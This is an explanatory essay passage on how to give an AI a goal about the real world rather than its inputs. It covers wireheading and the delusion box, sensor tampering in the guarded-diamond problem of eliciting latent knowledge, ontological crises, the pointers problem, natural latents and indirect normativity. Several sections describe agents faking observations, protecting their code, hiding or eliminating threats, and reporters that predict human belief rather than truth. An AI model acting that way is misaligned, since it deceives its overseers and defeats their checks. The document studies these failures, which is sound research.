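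| Knowledge-seeking | How many hypotheses about the world it can rule out | Not consistently, because the box cuts it off from the evidence it needs |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if we generously assume a perfect reward in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

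$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work yields 0.9 on average, that happens once the agent is about 91 per cent sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

They present these results as "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs. The statement about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly applies only to a version that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

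An agent that only feeds itself rewards may still be dangerous. Hutter thought that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because this would lead to its death and so to little reward in the long run, although he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. In their paper, when the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent comes to behave, under certain conditions, like an agent whose only task is to survive. It can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so it has to protect its code. For the goal-seeking agent, they mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways to reach a safe place in which to use the box.

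### Utility over the variables of a model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy with two steps. The agent first infers a model q of its environment from the history h of its actions and observations. It then computes utility from what the model represents. Let z be a possible history of the model's internal states, including variables that the agent never observes. The utility of h is

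$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z).$$

In the coffee example, z indicates whether the cup is full, and u is the probability that it is, given everything the robot has done and seen. The right-hand column of the first table shows this probability.

This u is still a function of the history, so Wyeth and Hutter's agents could in principle maximise it. The limit on AIXI is therefore less strict than it first seems, because some function of actions and observations does give the expected amount of diamond. But a designer would have to write that function without knowing which model the agent will learn.

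Hibbard shows how this can work in a toy world with three on-off variables, of which the agent can see only two. The visible pair repeats every seven steps, apart from a disturbance in about one step in a hundred. At one point in the cycle "on, off" is followed by "off, off", and at another by "on, on", so the visible values alone don't determine what comes next. The shortest model that explains the cycle needs a third variable. The agent's utility is 1 whenever a certain part of its action equals "the environment variable that is not observed", which refers to exactly one variable in the learned model. The agent could overwrite what it sees, but Hibbard proves that it won't, because it would lose track of the cycle and guess the hidden variable less accurately.

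Researchers call such self-deception wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supports Hibbard's conclusion in a different formal setting. An agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world, but it does if its utility equals the reward it receives. The paper distinguishes this from a subtler failure, in which an agent that must learn its utility function shifts the evidence towards functions that are easier to satisfy.

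Hibbard offers examples of his remedy but no general proof, and he notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world no longer needs to observe that world. More importantly, the utility function has to contain a specification that matches some structure in a model that doesn't exist yet. He suggests using text, images or mathematical descriptions for the specification, and explicitly assumes that a matching algorithm is available. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. In his example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the algorithm has to find both John Smith and his health in the model. A human reader does this matching when interpreting one of Jackson's designations.

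The model must also be accurate. On his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. Similarly, if the coffee robot's model assumes that the camera always shows the cup, the robot will infer from the photograph that the cup is full, and the objective over the cup will favour the photograph just as the image objective does.

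### Finding the cup in the model

Suppose the robot has learned one of two models. Model A has one variable for whether the cup is full and another for whether a photograph covers the lens, and it predicts that the next frame will show coffee if either is true. Model B has a single variable, "the next frame shows coffee", which is true with probability 0.9 after brewing and 1 after putting up the photograph. If the robot starts with an empty cup and takes one of these two actions, both models predict the same frames with the same probabilities. Footage of such trials therefore cannot favour A, and a preference for short programs would probably favour B. A utility function that depends on locating the cup in the learned model would fail on B, which has no variable for the cup. If the function instead uses the variable that best matches pictures of coffee, it becomes the image objective again.

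More varied experience helps. If the robot brews and puts up the photograph, and a draught later blows the photograph away, the next frame depends on what is in the cup. A model that predicts such frames well must keep track of the cup's contents, but not necessarily in one variable that a person or a matching algorithm could recognise. The information might be spread over thousands of numbers that also encode other things. Hutter says that any ontology, meaning any stock of objects and properties, is "implicit" in AIXI's programs.

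Arbital gives an extreme case in which one of AIXI's programs might simulate a universe where an intelligent civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show next. To get the amount of diamond from this program, a utility function would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts, which might not include a count of the diamonds in our world. Arbital suggests restricting the agent to a more readable class of hypotheses than all possible programs. Hibbard's toy world depends on such a restriction, because its agent considers only small networks of on-off variables. Today's trained models are much less readable, so researchers have looked for ways to make a model itself report what it represents.

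### A guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes recent footage and a candidate plan and predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the plan whose predicted video that model rates highest. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake gets a perfect score, and so does one that makes the camera show an old recording.

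More sensors would make such plans harder. In the coffee example, a scale under the cup would force the robot to add water to the cup as well as use the photograph. If tricking both sensors worked less than nine times in ten, the robot would brew the coffee instead. Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors but don't want safety to depend on them, since a more capable system may find plans that fool them all.

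The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it could not predict the doctored video. This information is the "latent knowledge" of the title. To extract it, one could train a reporter, an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would supply the training answers for scenes simple enough that they are sure what happened, and hope that the reporter also answers correctly in scenes they can't judge.

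At least two reporters would do well in training. The *direct translator* translates the facts in the predictor's model into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the plan to predict what a person who saw them would believe. The two disagree only when a plan fools people.

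The training data cannot favour the direct translator, because people produced the labels. Suppose they label 1,000 scenes and a trick fools them in ten. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990, so training pushes towards the simulator. If people made no errors, both would match all 1,000, and nobody knows which one training would find.

### Attempts to favour the translator

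Christiano and colleagues search for a training method by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a case where it fails. The builder might have a person operate the vault, tamper cleverly with the camera, and label the scene herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, and she exploits one that somebody watching, who considers only a few of them, doesn't think of. A reporter that imitates this watcher gets the scene wrong, but one that imitates a watcher who checks all hundred gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

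Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, which should make it larger than a translator. However, that model stays the same size as predictors grow, while translation may become more complicated with every layer between the predictor's variables and everyday objects. If so, the penalty would favour the simulator once the predictor is large enough.

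The builder can also penalise reporters that wait for the predictor to finish its video, since a translator only needs to know where the diamond is. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A bad reporter can therefore answer "yes" before the video is finished. Comparing answers across similar scenes might expose a simulator that reports tampering only where it is visible, but the breaker replies that a reporter could learn to look consistent.

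Each of these counterexamples shows a way a method could fail, but not how likely that failure is. Christiano and colleagues chose to test methods this way because they fear that methods that work on present systems may break down soon after AI surpasses people. They also limit the problem to clear-cut questions, so they don't have to settle whether a chipped or synthetic diamond counts as a diamond. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year.

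### Later evidence

To tell the two reporters apart, an experimenter needs cases in which people would be wrong, the model has the correct information, and the experimenter knows the truth some other way. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) builds such cases artificially and includes a small text version of the diamond in the vault. Language models learn to predict several yes-or-no measurements and whether all of them will be positive, which is the best available guess at the real outcome. For individual measurements, their scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across four datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models could therefore predict the measurements, but a model that represented only the measurements might do equally well, so these scores are not evidence that anyone can extract the real outcome from the model.

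*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get around the limits of human judgment by training a language model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. Users then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The paper cites findings from 2022 that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find directions in a model's internal activity that track truth without using labelled examples. Both findings make it more plausible that the model has the knowledge this method tries to elicit. But on questions that people can check, "true" and "what a well-informed person would believe" coincide, so a direction that tracks one also tracks the other. The method also has to extrapolate from real evaluators to an ideal one, and a model could do this by simulating a very careful human.

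A gap between what models register and what they report is easier to demonstrate. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes experiments that altered the answers of 19 language models while the models were still writing them. All 19 assigned lower probabilities to the words after the change. Yet almost none reported tampering, and models that did mention something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing. These experiments don't test the two reporters, because a model can assign a word a low probability without representing why it is there, and "typo" may be its best guess. But they do mean that the coffee robot's owner couldn't rely on asking the robot whether anything was wrong with the picture, even if its internal state had changed when the photograph went up.

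## What happens to the objective when the AI describes the world in other terms than ours?

Suppose a designer defines the coffee robot's objective over the variable in its world model that tracks whether the cup is full. The robot keeps learning, and a month later it adopts a model that predicts kitchens better. The new model represents the movement of liquids but has no variable for full cups. The objective function has not changed, but it is undefined for every state of the new model.

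An agent faces an ontological crisis when its objective is defined in terms of one model of the world and it adopts another model that may lack those terms. De Blanc (2011) introduces the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its objective defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear at all. An agent that scores only its own inputs avoids the crisis, because the inputs stay the same whatever model it uses, but it may prefer a photograph of coffee to actual coffee.

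### Translating a goal into a new model

Let $O_0$ be the set of states in the old model and $O_1$ the set in the new one. The utility function U is defined only on $O_0$. The remedy that de Blanc proposes is a map φ from new states to old ones, so that a new state s gets the utility

$$U'(s) = \sum_{s' \in O_0} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U(s').$$

The map gives probabilities because a new state may not correspond to any single old one.

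He tests this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The first step is to write each model as tables of probabilities. For each action x, a table $T^x$ gives the chance of moving from any square to any other, and a table A gives the chance of each observation on each square. The second step is to look for φ and a map ψ in the opposite direction, from old states to new. Good maps allow either model to simulate the other. To predict a step in the new corridor, one translates the agent's position into the old corridor, takes the step there and translates the result back. The answer should match the new model's direct prediction.

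A search program then adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as the second gives less probability to what happens under the first. (The observation terms here follow the paper's description. Its printed formula multiplies tables whose sizes do not match.)

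The best maps that the program found translate the squares as follows:

| New square | Old square | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent therefore walks to the right end of the longer corridor, which is surely what its designer would want. If its goal had been the third of the four squares, it would now go to the fourth of the five.

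The maps are not perfect. Suppose the agent steps right from the middle of the new corridor, which takes it to the fourth square. The simulation through the old corridor gives that square a probability of only 36 per cent, with 50 per cent for the right end and 14 per cent for staying in the middle. No maps could remove all such errors, because the agent needs three steps to cross one corridor and four to cross the other.

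The paper calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges its limits. The search often got stuck on inferior maps, so the result is the best of ten runs. The calculation is infeasible for large models, and it assumes a finite number of states and unchanged sensors and actions.

Two other weaknesses would remain even with unlimited computing power. Every new state has to map to something, so the method produces a map even when the new model contains nothing like the old goal. The method also relies only on the structure of the two models, and de Blanc requires that the labels of states make no difference. Suppose both models of a vault distinguish a real diamond from a perfect fake, but the diamond and the fake look alike and respond alike to every action. A map that swaps them then fits exactly as well as one that does not, for the same reason that axioms could not rule out Putnam's swap of the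 coffee and the fern.

### Diamonds made of the wrong atoms

A thought experiment shows what can happen if nobody translates the objective. Imagine that people who know about atoms but not nuclei build a diamond maximiser. It works like AIXI, except that it considers only simulated universes of classical atoms as hypotheses. In its simulations, carbon atoms are objects of type 6, and its utility is the number of type-6 objects bound to exactly four others of that type. To set other difficulties aside, suppose it can also calculate what its webcam would show in each simulated universe.

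The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses describes a universe with such physics, but some can still reproduce the webcam's pictures. The simplest of these is probably a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. This hypothesis is absurd to us, but the agent has no better one. It now tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the classical universe that it believes surrounds the computer.

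Such an agent behaves exactly like one that accepts quantum physics but does not care what happens in a quantum world. Suppose the second agent gives every quantum world the same utility c, and believes with a tiny probability p that it lives in a world of classical atoms. The expected utility of an act a is

$$EU(a) = (1-p)\,c + p\,D(a),$$

where D(a) is the diamond it expects from a if the world is classical. The first term is the same for every act, so only the second affects the choice, however small p is. The agent would pass up an act that fills our world with diamonds for one that might add a single diamond outside the giant computer. It is hard to guess what it would actually do.

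Designers today know about quantum fields, but physicists have had that picture for less than a century, and there may be something more fundamental. A real machine would probably have problems long before any such discovery, because it cannot simulate everything atom by atom. It will model wings for problems about aeroplanes and atoms for problems about chemistry. Whenever it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, an objective written for the old representation may fail, even though the physics has not changed.

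### What rebinding requires

Common sense suggests that the agent should conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and apply its old objective to those nuclei. Attaching the objective to the new model is called utility rebinding. It would require a program that finds diamond in any model the agent might adopt, and the agent would have to rerun it after every change of model. Even if the agent used only models the program could read, the designer would need a description that picks out diamond in all of them.

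The objective could describe diamond by its structure, for instance as a material made of things that each bind to four others like themselves in a tetrahedron. It could also describe diamonds by what they cause, as "whatever causes pictures of diamonds". But cameras and jewellers also cause pictures of diamonds, so the causal description doesn't single out the diamonds themselves. Causal theories of reference face the same difficulty.

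Alternatively, the designer could permanently fix a coarse model of the world and let the agent adopt only new theories that come with a map into that model. The objective would then always have a value, but the agent could never adopt a true theory that lacks such a map.

Rebinding can also decide questions that nobody has considered. The old model had only one kind of carbon. After the agent discovers neutrons, it has to choose between "six protons", which includes carbon-14, and "six protons and six neutrons", which excludes it. Both rules fit everything the designers had in mind, and physics doesn't show which one better captures what they wanted.

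This matters little for diamonds, but suppose the objective is to protect people, and the old model treats a person as a basic object. A new model describes brains by their regions and minds by their abilities. Chimpanzees have much the same brain regions as humans, with a smaller frontal cortex, and they can plan but do not use recursive language. A rule based on brain regions might count them as people, but a rule based on language would exclude both chimpanzees and newborn babies. Whoever picks the rule therefore also decides how much chimpanzees matter. If the agent picked the map with the smallest prediction error, as in the corridor, it would settle a moral question on grounds unrelated to morality.

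The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but only if it can find them in its new model, which may represent them in different terms. For example, an agent whose objective defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms might find only quantum fields in the new model and conclude that it has no programmers to ask.

The regress is less hopeless than it sounds. The designer would have to keep only the programmers identifiable across models, after which the agent could ask about everything else. Programmers may also be easier to identify than most things, for instance as the agents that caused the AI's code to exist. (Formal definitions of the people to be consulted raise problems of their own.)

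### The pointers problem

So far, the mismatch has been between a machine's objective and its own revised model of physics. The alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that the same mismatch exists from the start between a machine and the people it is supposed to help, and called this the pointers problem.

He models a person as an ideal expected-utility maximiser, to show that the problem does not depend on human irrationality. Her world model is a network of causes and effects among variables X, and she chooses the act

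$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(X) \mid do(a)\,],$$

where do(a) means that she brings about a rather than merely observing it. Most of the variables in X are latent. She sees patches of colour and infers trees, cars and other people's moods, and her utility function takes these inferred things as its inputs.

A person cares about the true values of the variables in her model of the world, not about her estimates of them. If a friend disappeared ten years ago, she can want him to be living happily somewhere, even though she will never find out. Her behaviour reveals little about such wishes, because nothing she does affects whether they come true. But the variables exist only in her model, so it is unclear what their "true values" are in a machine's model that lacks them. The machine can adopt her model, which may predict badly, or keep its own better one, in which her utility function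 is undefined.

The difficulty is most obvious when a variable turns out to refer to nothing. Suppose the robot's owner burns incense for her grandfather's ghost. Let G be 1 if the ghost is content and 0 otherwise, and let her utility be 10G, minus 1 for the trouble of any ritual. In her model, the ghost is content with probability 0.8 if she burns incense, 0.5 if she tells the family stories about him, and 0.3 if she does neither. The robot's model contains no ghosts. It could treat G in at least three ways:

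| What the robot does with G | Incense | Stories | Neither | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the owner's model | 7 | 4 | 3 | Incense |
| Sets G to 0, since no ghost is content | −1 | −1 | 0 | Neither |
| Reads G as "the family remembers him", with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | Stories |

Each reading leads to a different act, and the utility function does not favour any of them.

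Her beliefs may already include how she would react if she learned that there are no ghosts. If ghosts are a small part of her life, the robot can predict that reaction and act on it. But if her reasons for being honest and loyal depend on her ancestors' approval, she may not trust her first reaction and may want time to think. The robot would then need to know which ways of changing her mind she would endorse, which is harder to model than her reaction.

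A machine can also lack a variable that is useful to people. For example, five symptoms, including insomnia and fatigue, tend to occur together. A model that links every pair needs ten links, while one with a single hidden cause called "depression" needs only five. But many psychologists think no such cause exists and the symptoms reinforce one another. A machine that tracks all ten links might treat patients better than any doctor, but it would have no variable for the depression they want to get rid of. It would be disastrous if the machine instead adopted the goal of convincing them their depression was gone.

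People handle a similar mismatch when they trust an expert. A patient may believe that a psychiatrist judges depression better than she does, even if she could not follow how the psychiatrist's theory divides it up. Perhaps, then, a machine does not need a complete translation of a person's model of the world, as long as that person has good reason to think the machine's estimates track what she cares about. This weaker condition seems easier to meet, but she has to judge the machine by its reports and results. As in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, a machine can do well on both by predicting what she will believe.

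### The hope that concepts converge

Wentworth also gives a reason for optimism. Anyone who examines one tree learns something about other trees, and so would an alien or an AI. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world contains many such patterns, so a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts. If so, most human concepts have counterparts in the machine's model, though ghosts are an exception. Lewis similarly hoped that natural properties would fix what words refer to, but the hypothesis doesn't require his metaphysics, because it is a prediction about what learners find useful.

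Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this hope into a theorem. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that both agents can observe. A latent variable Λ is *natural* over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. All the information that they share goes through Λ.
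- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once that is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about the details of a distant chunk.

In a case closer to the robot's task, a barista pours two cups from a pot that holds either coffee or tea. The amount of foam and the height of the liquid vary independently from cup to cup. We can tell from either cup which drink was in the pot, and once we know the drink, examining one cup doesn't help us predict anything more about the other. "Coffee or tea" is therefore a natural latent over the two cups.

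The theorem concerns two agents, here the owner and the robot. It assumes that they agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that they assign the same probability to every combination of the two. It also assumes that each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, though the two latents may otherwise be completely different. Under these assumptions, the owner's latent is *guaranteed* to be a function of the robot's, whichever latent the robot uses, if and only if the owner's is natural.

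The proof that naturalness is enough is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given any value of the robot's latent, the cups are independent. If that value left, say, a one-half probability that the drink was coffee, the two cups would indicate different drinks half the time. They never do, so the robot's latent must already determine the drink. Conversely, the robot might use the complete state of the first cup as its latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, because the second cup can add nothing to what is already known about the first. The guarantee can therefore hold only if the first cup alone determines the owner's variable, and the same argument applies to the second cup, which gives the redundancy condition.

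The result still holds approximately if its conditions are slightly violated. Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty about a variable in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. If mediation holds to within $\varepsilon_{med}$ bits and redundancy to within $\varepsilon_{red}$, then the robot's latent determines the owner's to within $\varepsilon_{med} + 2\varepsilon_{red}$ bits.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so mediation is exact. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly from coins that are almost fair. The bias therefore determines the majority to within about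 0.12 bits.

Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one must be a quantity that each part determines with certainty and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. Whether the owner *has* the coffee is not a natural latent over two halves of the cup, because who paid cannot be determined from either half. It might come close to being one over the receipt and the barista's memory. The theorem does not help with ghosts, because the world contains no record of them to agree about.

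Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words stand for which latents over which parts of the world. The diamond vault example had a similar problem, since nobody knew how to make training find the direct translator. The assumption of equal predictions is also hard to meet, because people would want a capable machine partly because it predicts better than they do. The agents may disagree about other observations, so the theorem is most useful for ordinary matters that people already predict well.

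### Do separately trained networks agree?

Whether learners converge in practice is an empirical question. In support of convergence, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the likely meanings. They also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text.

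The main experiment behind this claim used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each picture, the experimenters found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions and counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision model. *The Platonic Universe*, by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, reports a similar trend among models trained on different kinds of astronomical data.

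Two groups have since re-examined the evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the data are pure noise. Wider networks produce more chance similarity, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the pictures and counting only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data.

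Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction removed most of the trend in measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data. The correlation between one common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise reports more convergence in structure than in geometry.

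Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match in any detail. Among only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have another car as its nearest neighbour because nothing more similar is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the share of matching neighbours among the nearest ten fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million, but it means that the two models' nearest neighbours almost never matched. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so size alone does not explain the drop. When they instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between pictures and text remained stable.

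Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. On reasoning benchmarks, newer models did not continue the earlier trend towards closer agreement with vision models, although the trend partly held on tests closer to next-word prediction. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

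If this is right, it offers some support for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Broad agreement might be enough to find "drink" in a machine's model. But a specification most needs agreement on finer distinctions, to rule out shortcuts to a coffee objective such as hot water with brown dye and a caffeine tablet.

Some similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612. The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. The chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe could also have inflated the scores, so the comparison is better evidence against raw CKA than against convergence. The trained models' representations were also most alike on hard problems,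 where their reasoning failed.

A machine that acts would need a model that predicts the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have studied convergence in vision and language but have hardly explored it in such models. The convergence experiments also compare networks with one another, whereas an objective has to match what people mean.

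*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that there is also no agreement on what the networks are supposed to be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection that better measurements of similarity would not answer. If two different things activate the same internal state, it is unclear whether the state represents one of them or "either one or the other", which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose two robots have identical internal states that respond both to a cup of coffee and to a photograph of one. Their similarity score would be perfect, but it would not settle whether either robot represents coffee or only "coffee or a picture of coffee".

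## Can the objective be defined indirectly, through the people who hold it?

The coffee robot's owner can tell whether she has coffee, even though she can't define it. A designer could formally define her instead of coffee, along with a procedure for consulting her. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. *Indirect decision theory* gives a short version, in which the utility of a possible world is how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

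A definition can be exact even if nobody can compute its result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives the example of the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is a definite whole number although no computer could count that far. Mathematicians still know that roughly one in 10³⁰ of the numbers below that limit is prime. A capable machine might likewise estimate how an exactly defined deliberation would end without carrying it out.

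A commenter on *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* recommended this approach to mlogan and linked to a formal version by Paul Christiano, but said that version doesn't work.

### From a person to a number

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes taking a mathematical model of one person, placing it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually settles on. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

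The model of the person has to come first. A formula cannot contain the owner herself, and her name would be one more ground term, but it can contain data about her. Suppose she spends a month answering questions at a computer, which stores every question and answer in a record D. One can then define her response to a new question s with AIXI's weights, which favour short programs:

$$H(s) = \arg\max_y \sum_{q\,:\;q \text{ reproduces } D,\;\; q(s)=y} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

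H(s) is the answer with the most support from short programs that reproduce the whole record. The formula doesn't need to mention neurons or persons, because the data are enough to identify her.

Next, the designer can write the environment as an ordinary program. It passes text to H and stores her replies. It also gives her a computer with unlimited speed and memory. She can use it to run models of other people or of herself, and to think for what would be centuries.

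The process ends by producing a single number, U. U is a constant rather than a function of outcomes, but the deliberators can still set it according to how well things go in the real world, because they have enough computing power to work out what happens there, including what the AI does. If the robot brings coffee, U might be 0.9, and if it brings cola, 0.2. The robot chooses the act that makes a high U most likely. It doesn't have to finish the calculation, because its owner's dislike of cola is already good evidence about the result. But it needs an unusual decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as affecting the result of a calculation about that choice.

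The AI may also be able to exploit that dependence. If the deliberators reason about how it would behave under various objectives, it may be able to influence which one they pick. They could put off reasoning about the AI until they know how to do so safely, but they would first have to notice the danger.

An AI might also be very good at acquiring power but bad at predicting how centuries of imaginary thought would end. And somebody who has thought alone for centuries may reach conclusions that no real person would accept. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the report about the guarded diamond, contains a later version meant to reduce both problems. In it, the owner delegates the judgment to a slightly later self, who lives in the real world under the AI's protection and can delegate again. The AI then only has to predict people in fairly ordinary circumstances. But a later self who realises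 that something in her past was a mistake has a reason to keep quiet, because if she reports it, the AI will steer towards a different future in which she never exists.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that choices about the model conceal choices about values. Hungry people are less charitable, so a designer might leave hunger out, but the capacity to go hungry may be part of what makes people care about each other. Somebody also has to decide how long the deliberation runs. The post remarks that humans have at least thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, whereas nobody has useful intuitions about how long a simulation should last. The deliberator could correct some of these choices herself, for instance by designing a better environment and moving into it, but she would do so with the character that the first model gave her.

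### Volition and metaethics

Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* bases the AI's objective on the wishes of humanity instead of one person. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. *Normative extrapolated volition* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations.

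A formal version needs at least a model of every person, a function that turns each model into a better-informed one, and a rule for combining the results. Yudkowsky's proposal describes these in English. To formalize a phrase like "a long conversation", the function would have to specify who talks and in what order the arguments come, because the order can affect the views people end up with.

June Ku's formal metaethics, MetaEthical.AI, goes further and includes code. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* defines a brain's rational utility function as the one that its own decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions without unrelated distortions of value. These decisions are about what to value or how to decide, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Distortions are changes in value from other causes, such as noise, biases and mere associations.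 Ku offers formal counterparts for notions that Yudkowsky left in English, but they apply only to a model of a brain in which "decision algorithm" already refers to something definite.

A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart* preferred Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of morality. The commenter also doubted that people's fundamental norms determine their moral views, which seem to depend heavily on the status games they happen to play. Some of those games may make people want to protect their views from further reflection.

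### A question and its answer

Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), locates a file rather than a person, as the other proposals do. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Somebody stores a question file q on a computer, and some time later an answer file r appears. The objective depends on what r would have contained if q had been different.

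The calculation starts from a set of possible universes, each of which develops from an initial state by fixed rules. In each universe it looks for the question file, using a pair of programs. Program f splits a state of the world ω into the file b and everything else, τ. Program g puts any other file b′ of the same length in its place. The pair has to satisfy

$$f(\omega) = (b,\tau) \quad\text{and}\quad f(g(b',\tau)) = (b',\tau) \;\text{ for every } b'.$$

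A pair gets more weight if its programs are short and fast, and if the altered worlds share most of their past with the original one. The calculation then replaces q with a new question, such as a request for a good way to score actions, and searches the future of the altered world for the answer. It treats the answer as a mathematical function that scores every action open to the AI between 0 and 1. Finally, it combines the scores from all the hypotheses, and the AI takes one action, the best it can find.

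Every answer has to carry a signature computed from both the answer and the question. Without the signature, the search might change a backup copy of q that nobody reads and then return an answer to the original question. The signature must take a lot of computation to produce, because f and g could otherwise forge it.

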